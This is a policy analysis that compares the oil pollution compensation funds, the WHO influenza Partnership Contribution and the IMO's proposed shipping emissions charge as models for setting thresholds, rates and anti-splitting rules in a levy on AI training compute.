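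Under the treaty, a company that crosses the threshold pays a fixed sum for every tonne it receives, including the tonnes below the threshold, so its bill jumps from zero at that point. The table applies the March 2026 rates and adds a hypothetical allowance for comparison.

| Oil received in each reference year | Bill | Bill with an allowance of 150,000 tonnes at the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| 149,000 tonnes | £0 | £0 |
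| 151,000 tonnes | £3,565 | £24 |
| 10 million tonnes | £236,073 | £232,532 |

At an assumed price of $70 a barrel, 150,000 tonnes of crude costs about $77 million, so no refinery would turn away a cargo to save £3,500. The Fund could also afford to remove the jump. An allowance for all 261 contributors would exempt about 39 million of the 1.4 billion tonnes, so the rate would have to rise by only about 3% to bring in the same money. The increase is this small because most contributors are far above the threshold. An allowance costs much more when the typical payer is only two or three times the threshold.

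The threshold exempts whole countries as well as small companies. In 2024, 38 member states received no oil that counted towards contributions, yet they have the same cover as other members. One of them was Trinidad and Tobago, where the Fund has paid £4.9 million in compensation since the *Gulfstream* spill of February 2024. Every member also has one vote on the levy, so Tuvalu, which received no such oil, has as much voting power as India, which received 17% of the total.

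The Supplementary Fund closes part of this gap by treating every member as if it received at least 1 million tonnes of oil a year. If companies in a country receive less, the government pays for the difference. Hungary and Slovakia, which have no coast, count for 1 million tonnes each. At the rate of the last levy, in 2017, a government would pay about £1,500 for the full 1 million tonnes, so the minimum is hardly a barrier to joining.

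### Associated companies and other ways around the line

An oil company that received 400,000 tonnes a year could split the oil equally among four subsidiaries, putting each below the 150,000-tonne threshold for payment. To prevent this, the treaty adds together the oil received in the same country by "associated" companies, meaning subsidiaries and companies under common control. If the total exceeds 150,000 tonnes, each company pays for the oil it received, even if its own amount is below the threshold. The four subsidiaries would therefore owe the same total as the original company.

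A threshold in physical units needs such a rule because nobody adds up the units for other purposes. A corporate group's consolidated accounts already show its total revenue and profit, but they don't have to show how many tonnes of oil its subsidiaries unloaded. A levy on compute would need the same kind of rule if a developer could split its training runs between affiliates.

National law decides which companies are associated, so the same corporate structure could owe money in one country and nothing in another. The rule also combines associated companies' oil only within a single country. A group that received 100,000 tonnes a year in each of ten member countries would receive a million tonnes in total and pay nothing, much like the developer with small sales in 50 countries under Ofcom's domestic revenue test.

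Another clause deals with leakage, since a company could otherwise avoid contributing by unloading its oil in a country outside the Fund and bringing it into a member country by pipeline. Under the treaty, that oil counts when it first arrives at an installation in a member country. Transfers between ships at sea don't count, but oil that arrives at one port and continues by sea to another counts twice. This double counting probably raises the shares of trading hubs such as Singapore and the Netherlands, which each account for about 6% of the total.

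### How the bills change after a spill

Contributions follow the Fund's expected payments, so they vary a great deal from year to year. A company that received 1 million tonnes in every relevant year would have owed these amounts, before any refunds:

| Due date | Bill |
|---|---|
| March 2004, after the *Prestige* spill off Spain | £60,500 |
| March 2021 | £0 |
| March 2025 | £42,100 |
| March 2026 | £23,600 |

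For each large spill, the Fund charges companies according to how much oil they received in the year before it happened. The *Bow Jubail* spilled fuel oil in Rotterdam in June 2018, and the 2026 levy for that spill still uses tonnages from 2017. A company therefore cannot lower its bill by cutting its imports after an accident, and a new company does not pay for damage from before it entered the market. But a company may receive an invoice for a business it sold years ago.

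The Fund returns any money left over from a large spill to the companies that paid, in proportion to their contributions. It collected £118 million for the *Erika* spill of 1999 and gave back £51.2 million. This method is fairer than the European Commission's treatment of surplus platform fees, which benefits whoever is paying in the year of the correction. But it is slow. The first *Erika* refund came in 2012, almost twelve years after the first payment.

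A fund for safety research could plan its spending, so its bills would not need to vary this much. Using a past reference year would still help, because each developer would know its own compute total before the budget was set.

### What governments have to do

The 1992 Fund invoices companies directly, and a government owes their contributions only if it has volunteered to. Governments must still give the Fund the name, address and tonnage of every contributor in their territory, and make sure these companies pay, using penalties if necessary. If a government's failure to report costs the Fund money, the other members can require it to make up the loss. The Fund may not reveal information about individual contributors except where its work strictly requires it. AI developers would probably demand the same protection for their compute figures.

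The 1992 Fund's weak point is reporting by governments, because the Fund cannot invoice a company it doesn't know about. Collecting the money after that is evidently a smaller problem, since by November 2025 companies had paid 99.58% of all the contributions the Fund had ever charged.

At the end of 2025, 30 members had reports outstanding, and seven of them had been behind for more than five years. The Dominican Republic had not completed a report for any year since 1999. But the unreported oil seems to be a small part of the total, since the Fund's estimates for 2024 added only about 1.4% to the tonnage governments had reported.

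IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026) describes two measures against this. Since 2016, the Fund has delayed spill compensation to governments that are two or more years behind with their reports, or whose companies are two or more years behind with their payments. It still assesses claims from these governments and from public bodies that work on the clean-up, but pays them only once the arrears are settled. Fishermen and hotel owners don't have to wait. At the end of 2025 the measure applied to 16 countries, including Russia, where the Fund has two open cases from 2024.

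Delayed compensation is a weak threat to a country that doesn't expect a spill, and the Dominican Republic has ignored it for years. In 2023 the members therefore authorised the Fund to estimate missing tonnages from outside data and bill companies on that basis. The Fund prepared estimates for six countries and asked their governments for comments. In March 2025 it sent the first invoices to companies in countries whose governments hadn't commented. A company whose estimate is too high now has a reason to ask its government for an accurate report.

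### A temporary cap for the largest contributor

A new international fund starts with few members, so one large country can pay for most of it. To limit this risk, the treaty barred the 1992 Fund from beginning work until at least eight countries had joined and their contributors received at least 450 million tonnes of oil a year. Article 36 *ter* then capped any one country's contributions at 27.5% of the total. IOPC Funds' *Assessment of Contributions* (1998) explains that the cap protected the oil industry of the largest contributing country, in practice Japan, from an excessive burden in the Fund's early years.

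Companies in the other countries had to cover the difference. IOPC Funds' *Capping of Contributions* (1996) illustrates this with a £2 million levy on 14 invented countries. Four of them join for the last three months of the year, so only a quarter of their oil counts.

| Country | Oil that counts | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270m tonnes | £864,000 | £550,000 |
| B | 100m tonnes | £320,000 | £408,450 |
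| Eight others | 230m tonnes | £736,000 | £939,435 |
| Four late joiners | 25m tonnes | £80,000 | £102,113 |

Without the cap, every company pays 0.32 pence per tonne. With it, companies in country A pay about 0.20 pence and companies everywhere else pay about 0.41 pence. Companies outside country A would therefore pay about twice as much as their competitors inside it for the same oil, which was tolerable because both rates were tiny.

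The cap was due to end after five years, or earlier if the members' oil reached 750 million tonnes a year. The Fund opened in May 1996, and its members' oil passed that total on 16 May 1998. The early end caused a dispute over the *Nakhodka*, a tanker that had spilled oil off Japan in January 1997. In October 1997 the members had approved a levy of £30 million for the spill but let the Fund's director postpone the invoices. He decided in June 1998 that he didn't need the money yet. Any later levy required a new decision, and by then the cap no longer applied.

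Japan asked the members to apply the cap to the next £30 million anyway, arguing that the cap was meant for exactly this kind of accident. The director conceded that an uncapped levy would defeat the purpose of the rule and left the choice to the members. The sums were modest. If Japanese companies had received 40% of the oil, the end of the cap would have cost them £3.75 million. The members could have avoided the argument by linking the cap to the date of the spill, as they had done with the tonnages.

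The Supplementary Fund opened in 2005 with a stricter cap of 20% on any one country's share of the levy. Japan accounted for 31.64% of the oil in the first levy, so its companies paid about half as much per tonne as the others. This cap ended once the members' oil passed 1 billion tonnes. In both funds, wider membership has since kept each country's share below the old cap. India is now the largest contributor to the 1992 Fund, at 17%, and Japan is the largest in the Supplementary Fund, at 16%.

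An international fund can also shrink. The 1992 Fund replaced one from 1971, and as countries moved to the new fund, the old one had less oil it could charge for. The total fell from a peak of 1.2 billion tonnes to 250 million by the end of 1999, according to Steamship Mutual, a shipping insurer. For a £10 million claim, that raised the charge to companies in the remaining countries from 0.8 pence to 4 pence per tonne.

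### The American alternative

The United States attends the 1992 Fund's meetings only as an observer. It has its own Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Congress created in 1986. A tax of 5 cents a barrel took effect in January 1990, and later that year Congress passed a new law on liability for spills in response to the *Exxon Valdez* disaster in Alaska. The tax covers domestic crude as well as imports and has no equivalent of the 150,000-tonne threshold. The refinery operator pays for crude that arrives at a refinery, while importers pay for finished products, according to NEFI's *Oil Spill Tax To Expire December 31, 2025* (2025). Refiners and importers usually pass the tax on to their customers, Argus Media reported when an earlier version lapsed.

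At its last rate of 9 cents a barrel, the tax came to about 66 cents per tonne of crude. The 1992 Fund's charge for March 2026 is about 3 cents per tonne, at an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound. The American rate was higher partly because the American fund covers much more than tankers and built up a large reserve, while the international fund collects money mainly as needed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, the American fund held $9.6 billion in September 2024. It earned $362 million in interest that year, more than Congress had recently been withdrawing annually.

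That reserve has covered repeated lapses in the tax. Congress let the tax expire at the end of 1994 and didn't bring it back until 2006, when the fund's balance had fallen to $485 million. The tax lapsed again for all of 2019. The IRS, the US tax authority, has confirmed that it expired for a third time on 31 December 2025, and The Tax Adviser still listed it as expired in June 2026. Revenue from such a gap is probably lost for good. A tax specialist at KPMG told Argus Media that Congress was very unlikely to make the tax retroactive, and refiners could hardly collect the money from past customers. The 1992 Fund's members can also skip a levy, but they don't need to pass a new law to resume it.

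The American fund covers spills from some sources that don't pay the tax that finances it. It covers "oil of any kind", but in 2011 the IRS decided that the tax did not apply to crude from oil sands. Bills to tax that crude were before Congress in 2025. Cargo ships are also covered without paying. A compute levy that left out some forms of training would have a similar gap.

By running its own fund instead of joining the 1992 Fund, the United States gained control over the levy rate and the spending. Its fund can also spend up to $1.5 billion on one incident, about five times the 1992 Fund's limit. Congress can use the money for other work on oil spills, whereas the 1992 Fund pays for little besides compensation and its own costs. But the American fund gets no contributions from abroad, so American oil companies and their customers have to supply the whole reserve.

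Members of the 1992 Fund can spread the cost of a bad year across companies in dozens of other countries, and don't have to set aside billions in advance. The tradeoff is a lower limit on compensation, although the Supplementary Fund raises it to about $1 billion for countries that join. Neither the 1992 Fund nor the American fund is large enough for the worst case. BP and the other companies responsible for the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* spill paid about $67 billion, seven times the American fund's balance in 2024. The American fund stayed solvent because those companies could afford to pay.

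## Two United Nations schemes, for pandemic influenza and for shipping emissions

Companies pay into the oil pollution funds because treaties and national laws require them to, but the World Health Organization (WHO) collects about $28 million a year from makers of influenza products without any legal power to demand it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has drafted a much larger charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, but its members have twice put off adopting it.

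### Half the cost of a laboratory network

WHO coordinates a network of influenza laboratories, with 151 national centres in 127 countries as of mid-2023. The laboratories share samples of viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers use the samples to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. According to the *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework*, WHO's members unanimously agreed in May 2011 on what manufacturers should give in return. Companies that use the network make a yearly cash payment, called the Partnership Contribution, and separately promise WHO a supply of their products for the next pandemic.

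Governments set the cash total at half the network's running costs, which they put at about $56.5 million for 2010. A 2016 review for WHO surveyed the laboratories and gave a rough estimate of $122 million, half of which would be $61 million. The estimate is weak because only 19 laboratories supplied complete figures. The framework allows the contribution to change with the costs, and in 2023 WHO's advisers discussed raising it, but WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* still gives the amount as $28 million. If the 2016 estimate is right, companies pay less than a quarter of the network's running costs.

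### How WHO divides the bill

The drug industry proposed the basis for dividing the total. *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use* (Hermann, 2012) reported that the industry's international federation, IFPMA, had spent six months on a formula based on influenza vaccine sales. By then, countries had been sharing viruses under the new rules for over a year, but companies had not yet paid anything.

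Under the resulting formula, each company places itself in one of 23 bands according to its average yearly sales of influenza products. Each band has a weight, w. If B is the total to collect, a company owes

B × w / (sum of w for all contributors)

Suppose the weights of all contributors add up to 200. A company with a weight of 10 owes $1.4 million of the $28 million. If its sales grow enough to move it into a band with a weight of 12, it owes about $1.66 million. A new weight changes the whole bill, unlike a step in a banded rate, but with 23 bands the jumps can be fairly small.

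A company's bill also depends on who else is paying, as with New York's charge. Companies have complained that their bills vary too much to budget for, even though the formula averages sales over four years. At the time of the review, those years were the three latest and 2009, when an influenza pandemic raised sales.

The review's account of the formula mentions no sales threshold for exempting manufacturers. Few of the organisations that WHO contacts pay. In 2015 WHO sent questionnaires to 256 organisations, received 90 replies and identified 39 contributors, which would owe an average of about $720,000 each. Many of the others were probably research institutions with no products to sell, but some companies and campaign groups told the reviewers that some organisations that should contribute do not.

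One late questionnaire also delays every company's bill, because WHO cannot calculate any share until it has every contributor's sales band. A cost-recovery levy on compute would have the same problem unless the authority could estimate a missing figure and correct it later.

Hermann also describes an alternative for organisations whose gains don't show up in sales. James Love, director of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, suggested that they state the value of their own patent rights and pay on that basis. WHO could then buy a licence, or let somebody else buy it, at the stated price. A company that valued a $10 million licence at $2 million to reduce its contribution would risk having to sell it for $2 million. The formula still relies on sales, so it misses these gains, as the revenue tests for AI developers do.

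### Where the money goes

Up to 10% of the contributions pays for the office that runs the scheme. Of the rest, 70% goes to preparedness, such as training laboratory staff, and 30% to a reserve for the next influenza pandemic. If the office took its full 10% of $28 million, it would receive $2.8 million, leaving $17.6 million for preparedness and $7.6 million for the reserve. WHO's general overheads reduce these sums. Of the $92.8 million received for 2012 to 2015, 56% went to preparedness, 25% to the reserve, 9% to the office and 10% to overheads.

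No country keeps a share of what its companies pay. WHO spends most of the preparedness money on laboratories and disease surveillance, in countries it selects partly by their level of development and the gaps in their systems. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports support for 86 countries.

Governments control the split through WHO's Executive Board, which set it at 70:30 in 2012 on the recommendation of an advisory group. Technical experts review the proposed projects every two years. Companies can comment but don't decide, and some object to paying every year while the reserve sits unused. The 2016 review argued that the reserve was far smaller than a pandemic would require, which is fair, but any fund that saves for a rare event will face this complaint. The reserve held $76.7 million by June 2023.

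### Why companies pay

Companies pay nearly everything they owe, but slowly. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023) reports that by June 2023 WHO had received between 97% and 99% of the contributions for each year from 2013 to 2021, and 68% of those for 2022. By the end of 2022, it had received 52% of that year's contributions. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2019) shows that companies had paid 54% of the 2018 contributions by the end of that year, and the share later rose to 97%.

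Companies need the viruses, but the rules tie access to a promise of products, not directly to the cash payment. Each manufacturer makes this promise in a separate contract with WHO, which WHO's *Influenza* describes as a legally binding advance supply agreement. A vaccine maker typically promises to donate about 10% of its pandemic production or reserve it for WHO at an affordable price. WHO is supposed to suspend access for a company that refuses to sign, but only as a last resort, because a company without the virus cannot make a vaccine against it. WHO first writes to the company, approaches its government and sends senior officials to talk to its managers. According to the 2016 review, these steps helped negotiations with two manufacturers.

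The reviewers found no way to enforce the cash contribution beyond negotiation and the threat of publicly embarrassing a company. They recommended a similar series of steps against companies that pay late or not at all.

Access probably still matters indirectly, because manufacturers have an interest in keeping countries willing to share viruses. IFPMA says one manufacturer lost 40% of its vaccine production capacity in 2021, when it was unclear whether it could legally use the best strain from one country. IFPMA was lobbying against national laws on virus samples and did not name the company, so the figure needs some caution. It also said that expanding the WHO scheme would not solve that problem. But the example suggests how much a usable virus can be worth to a manufacturer compared with a contribution of $720,000.

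The industry's role in designing the formula also helped, according to the review. Resistance comes mainly from companies that benefit less from the network. Some makers of diagnostic tests use it only occasionally and consider a yearly payment unfair, although they still earn money from products they developed with its help.

### A charge on part of a ship's emissions

The IMO's proposed Net-Zero Framework is meant to bring greenhouse gas emissions from international shipping to net zero by 2050. It combines a fuel standard with a price on emissions. As Il Nautilus' *Shipping* (2026) explains, the standard limits the emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, including emissions from producing the fuel, and becomes stricter over time.

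The draft sets two targets. A ship that meets the stricter one pays nothing. A ship that misses it pays a lower price for the excess up to the easier target and a higher price for anything beyond that. The initial prices are usually given as $100 and $380 a tonne. The yearly bill is then

E × (p₁ × g₁ + p₂ × g₂)

where E is the energy the ship uses, g₁ is the excess per unit of energy between the two targets, g₂ is the excess beyond the easier target, and p₁ and p₂ are the two prices.

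For example, a large ship uses 500 million megajoules of energy a year and emits 90 grams per megajoule, or 45,000 tonnes in total. If the targets are 75 and 87 grams, it pays $100 a tonne on 6,000 tonnes and $380 a tonne on 1,500 tonnes. That comes to $1.17 million, or $26 for each tonne it emits.

The stricter target works like an allowance, and the two prices work like a banded rate. But the allowance grows with the ship's energy use, so a ship that burns twice as much of the same fuel gets twice the free emissions and pays twice as much. An allowance of 10^26 FLOP in a compute levy would be the same size for every developer, which would favour small developers more. Exempting a fixed percentage of each developer's compute would be closer to the shipping scheme, but it would have the same effect as lowering the levy rate for everyone.

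### The line at 5,000 gross tonnage

The framework would apply to oceangoing ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. These ships produce over 85% of global shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). The threshold leaves out less than 15% of emissions, from vessels such as tugs, most fishing boats and small coastal cargo ships. That is a modest loss in return for not having to check the fuel records of many small vessels.

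A ship's tonnage determines whether it is covered, but the amount it owes depends on its fuel, so the tonnage limit is a cliff threshold. A ship just above the limit that used 100 million megajoules of the same fuel as in the example would owe $234,000 a year, while one just below it would owe nothing. An owner ordering a new ship could avoid that annual charge by choosing a slightly smaller design. The equivalent jump in the oil pollution funds is only about £3,500.

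A fixed tonnage threshold should also stay effective for longer than a compute threshold. Ships don't get smaller as technology improves, so the threshold should keep covering most emissions for a long time.

### A fund without national shares

Ships would pay into an international fund, and the countries where they are registered would not keep a share. Registration would be a poor basis for dividing the revenue because owners from all over the world register their ships in a few countries, notably Liberia and Panama. Under such a split, those two would collect a great deal of money for emissions from other countries' trade.

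The money would help poorer countries with the transition and reward ships that use very clean fuels. How to divide it between these purposes is a central question in the negotiations. In The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026), Tristan Smith, a professor at University College London, credits the balance between the two with making the draft possible and warns that negotiators could lose it in their search for a compromise. If more of the money goes to clean fuels, shipping companies get more of it back, but poorer countries have less reason to support the framework.

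The fund itself is also in dispute. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other mainly oil-producing states still opposed it in September 2026, even after negotiators proposed changes and a new name. Japan suggested letting shipowners direct their own contributions instead of paying a price set by the framework. Other governments firmly rejected this, according to observers of the closed talks. A Chinese proposal was better received. It included reward payments and might reduce the system to a single transaction.

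### From approval to postponement

The IMO's environment committee approved the draft rules in April 2025, and governments met that October for the further vote needed to adopt them. Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn the discussion for a year passed by a narrow majority, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The Trump administration had threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Governments would have to consider the same risk before backing an international AI levy.

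In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework. It argued that the draft would promote expensive and unavailable fuels, and it wanted rules that didn't restrict any type of fuel. American officials also describe the emissions price as a global carbon tax that consumers would pay. Algeria, Iraq, Kuwait, Russia and several other oil producers called for a consensus-based framework without punitive measures.

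The committee met again from 27 April to 1 May. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*, which relies largely on researchers at UCL, reports that 59 countries backed the draft as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it. Since October, five countries had returned to supporting it and ten had moved from abstention to support, while only two had moved the other way. The researchers favour strong rules, but the alternatives clearly had less support. Seven countries backed Japan's proposal and 24 backed one led by Argentina.

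The US State Department gave a different account of the same meeting, saying that the American-led coalition had made the IMO consider proposals without a carbon price (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*). Both accounts are partly right, since the original draft remained the main text and governments could submit amendments to it.

The voting rules favour delay because adopting the amendments requires a two-thirds majority of the treaty members that vote, whereas a simple majority can adjourn the discussion. If the 110 countries that took a position in the spring had voted the same way on adoption, supporters would have had 59 of the 74 votes they needed. In September, observers thought that at least two-thirds of countries supported a central system of pricing and rewards, though countries that agree on this approach may still disagree on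 the text.

Five more days of talks in late November failed to settle the remaining disputes over emission targets, ways to comply, institutions and rewards for clean fuels. On 30 November the IMO's secretary-general confirmed that the committee's regular meeting would run until 4 December, the day reserved for resuming the adjourned session. PortNews reports that this effectively shelved the vote and delayed adoption until at least 2027. The rules should enter into force 16 months after adoption, so they are unlikely to apply to ships before May 2028.

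MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026) quotes the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, as wanting a global framework as soon as possible, with the adjustments needed to win over more governments. Shipowners have to order ships that will last for decades, so they have reason to want the rules settled, even if the rules cost them money.

### Access and the size of the bill

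| | Influenza contribution | Shipping framework |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | WHO members adopted it unanimously, and companies helped design the formula | Two-thirds of the treaty members that vote must adopt it |
| Legal force | Cash payment not binding, supply contracts binding | Binding on ships once in force |
| What payers receive | Virus samples and a more secure supply of them | Rewards for very clean fuels |
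| Control of spending | Governments, through WHO's Executive Board | An international fund whose terms are in dispute |
| Scale | About $28 million a year | Probably billions of dollars a year |

One explanation for the different results is that the influenza network supplies manufacturers with material they need and would struggle to collect themselves, while most ships would pay for permission to keep doing what they already do. Countries that adopted the shipping framework could detain ships that didn't pay, but that would place a condition on port access ships already have.

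The difference in scale is at least as important. If the ships above the tonnage line emitted 800 million tonnes a year and paid an average of only $10 a tonne, they would owe $8 billion, almost 300 times the influenza contribution. If influenza products had sales of $5 billion a year, an $8 billion contribution would exceed the manufacturers' entire revenue from them, and access to samples would not be worth that much. Raising $28 million from the ships would cost them 3.5 cents a tonne. The large ship in the earlier example would pay about $1,600 a year, and governments seem very unlikely to threaten retaliation over that amount.

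The influenza scheme offers some evidence that companies are more likely to take part when the commitment is smaller. By June 2023, all six large manufacturers had signed a supply contract, as had seven of the ten medium-sized ones, but only one of the sixteen small ones. By July 2016, 30 of the 32 contributors that WHO billed for cash for 2013 had paid, as had 38 of the 42 for 2014. Access is legally tied to the contract and not to the cash, so if access were all that mattered, the contracts should have had the better record. Setting aside a tenth of production is a much heavier commitment than a modest yearly payment, especially for a small company whose entire output goes to its own government. The comparison is imperfect because WHO negotiated with the largest manufacturers first and the contracts take a long time to conclude.

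The funds for oil pollution and failing banks help separate the two explanations. Oil companies get no special access for contributing to the 1992 Fund, yet they have paid almost everything they owed, usually a few pence per tonne. Banks paid tens of billions of euros into the resolution fund, but their countries gained protection against bank failures in return. This suggests that an international charge can work if it is small or if the payers or their countries get enough in return. Four cases cannot establish a rule, and EU laws and courts also backed the bank fund.

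The cost to payers explains only part of the opposition to the shipping framework. The framework is meant to make ships use less oil, so oil exporters would lose sales even if the fund returned every dollar to shipowners. A compute levy just large enough to fund safety work would not threaten any country's exports in this way, though a levy designed to slow AI training might.

An AI safety fund could also offer payers benefits such as reports of attacks on other developers' models, or tests that it keeps private so that nobody can train a model to pass them. But cutting off a developer that refused to pay would make its models less safe, and WHO has the same problem with withholding viruses. The fund could more safely withhold a convenience, such as priority in the queue for testing before release.

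## Setting the exemption threshold for a compute levy

Oil companies and makers of influenza products pay international levies partly because the bills are small. Under a levy on training compute, the exemption threshold would affect how many developers share the cost and how large the biggest bills are.

Five hypothetical developers, A to E, train with 2,000, 1,000, 300, 110 and 90 units of compute in a year, where one unit is 10^24 FLOP. The threshold is 100 units, or 10^26 FLOP, and the base rate is $50,000 a unit. In the banded version, compute above 1,000 units costs $75,000 a unit.

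| Developer | Units | Cliff | Allowance | Banded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | $100.0m | $95.0m | $120.0m |
| B | 1,000 | $50.0m | $45.0m | $45.0m |
| C | 300 | $15.0m | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| D | 110 | $5.5m | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| E | 90 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | 3,500 | $170.5m | $150.5m | $175.5m |

The cliff raises $20 million more than the plain allowance, but it makes a developer's bill jump by $5 million at the threshold. The banded rate has no jump and raises the most, because developer A pays $25 million more than under the plain allowance.

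### The rate compared with the cost of compute

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, put the cost of training with 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million. That is $1 million a unit, so the base rate would add 5% to the cost. Erben and colleagues cite $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, in which case the levy would add about 7%.

Both estimates date from 2024, and chips have become cheaper to use since then. Erben and colleagues expect the computing power that a dollar buys to grow about 1.35-fold a year. After two years at that pace, a unit would cost between $380,000 and $550,000, and the levy would add 9% to 13% to that cost. A fixed dollar rate would double as a percentage of the cost roughly every 2.3 years, so the law should require regular rate reviews.

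A more recent training run, for the language model in *Thomson* (2026), used about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and took 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s. At that pace, one unit takes about 191,000 chip-hours, so the levy comes to 26 cents per chip-hour. If a B200 rented for $4 an hour (an assumed price), the levy would add 6.5% to the rental cost.

These figures imply that the chips ran at about 65% of their top speed, slightly above the usual range for language models. A developer whose chips reached only 30% would pay 12 cents an hour. A levy per FLOP therefore costs inefficient developers less per hour of chip time. Training the Thomson model took less than half a unit, so its developer could train more than 200 such models a year within the allowance.

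### Who pays when the allowance changes

A larger allowance exempts more developers, but the rate must rise to keep the fund's income the same. The table uses a fixed total of $150.5 million.

| Allowance | Rate per unit | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $43,000 | $86.0m | $43.0m | $12.9m | $4.7m | $3.9m |
| 100 units | $50,000 | $95.0m | $45.0m | $10.0m | $0.5m | $0 |
| 500 units | $75,250 | $112.9m | $37.6m | $0 | $0 | $0 |

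With an allowance of 500 units, A pays three-quarters of the total. B pays less than before despite the higher rate, because half of its compute is now exempt. The higher rate also causes a larger economic loss. If a unit costs $1 million and developers cut their training by 1% for every 1% increase in price, the loss rises from about $3.2 million with no allowance to $4.3 million at 100 units and $8.5 million at 500. The largest of these losses is less than 6% of the revenue.

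Proposals for international limits on AI training offer little guidance on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and only four give figures. Their thresholds for requiring a licence or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, and their thresholds for banning training range from 10^24 to 10^27. A levy doesn't forbid anything, so its threshold can depend on more ordinary considerations, such as the cost of collection. At the base rate and with no allowance, a developer that used 10^22 FLOP would owe $500, which might not cover the cost of checking its return.

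### A threshold for each model or for each developer

The American and European AI laws apply their compute tests to one model at a time. If a levy did the same, C would owe $10 million for a single run of 300 units and nothing for four runs of 75. Even A could avoid the levy by splitting its compute into 20 runs of 100 units. A developer would lose a lot by giving up a very large model to save 5%, but many developers train several medium-sized models anyway.

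A per-model threshold also requires rules for models built from other models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for each input. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, but they concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. Developers can also enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. If the levy applies to a developer's total compute for the year, each part counts when the developer trains it, and nobody has to decide what counts as a single model.

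A yearly total also gives a run that spans two calendar years the benefit of two allowances. If a developer's only training run uses 180 units between October and March, with 90 in each calendar year, the developer owes nothing. It would owe $4 million if the whole run fell in one year. Large runs usually take two to four months, so some will cross the new year even without planning. The saving can never exceed the value of one allowance, $5 million. The law could assign each run to the year in which it ends, but that would fail if developers began to update their models continuously.

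A company that splits 180 units equally between two affiliates, each of which trains one model, owes nothing under either kind of threshold. If the authority counts affiliates as one company, as the oil pollution funds do, the group owes $4 million under the allowance and $9 million under the cliff. Without such a rule, A could save $5 million under the allowance by dividing its training between two subsidiaries. Under the banded rate it would save $30 million, because neither subsidiary would reach the higher band.

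Developers could also split their work between cloud companies, which Erben and colleagues mention as a way to evade oversight. If each cloud company applied the allowance to its own customers, a developer that rented 90 units from each of two companies would pay nothing. Each corporate group should therefore claim a single allowance on its own return, even if the cloud companies collect the levy.

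### How a fixed threshold ages

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP exempts fewer developers each year because training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models developers will have released above several fixed compute thresholds by the end of each year. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
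|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Their calculation starts with the world's total AI compute, which they assume grows about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models that are released. They then assume the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of this training compute, and divide the rest among smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

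Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its 90% ranges. But they had used data from the same years to build it, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. The data also cover only "notable" AI models, such as those that many people use or cite, so the forecasts may be too low, especially for models far behind the largest.

More recent evidence fits the forecasts for 2026 fairly well but raises doubts about those for 2028. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's median of 24. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the largest runs of 2026 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, no model had passed 10^27, but a count of zero would still be within the forecast range.

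The assumed growth rate of 4.1-fold a year looks high. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over three years, the assumed rate multiplies the total by 69, while 2.5-fold growth multiplies it by 16. Developers could make up part of the difference by using a larger share of existing chips for training, but that share can't keep rising. The 2028 figures are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, unless the missing models outweigh the slower growth.

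The number of models matters less for a levy than for a regulator that has to assess each one, because one developer may own several models and sending more bills takes little work. Small developers have the most to lose if the threshold is not updated. If E's compute grew 3.5-fold in a year, the rate in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, it would use 315 units and owe $10.75 million. At 2024 prices, 100 units cost about $100 million in chip time. If prices keep falling at the pace Erben and colleagues describe, 100 units would cost only about $22 million five years later, and much smaller companies could exceed the threshold.

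Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found that, across more than 5,000 open models, the number of parameters needed to reach a given benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. A fixed threshold would therefore exempt increasingly capable models. However, parameter count is not the same as training compute, and a small model can still take a lot of compute to train.

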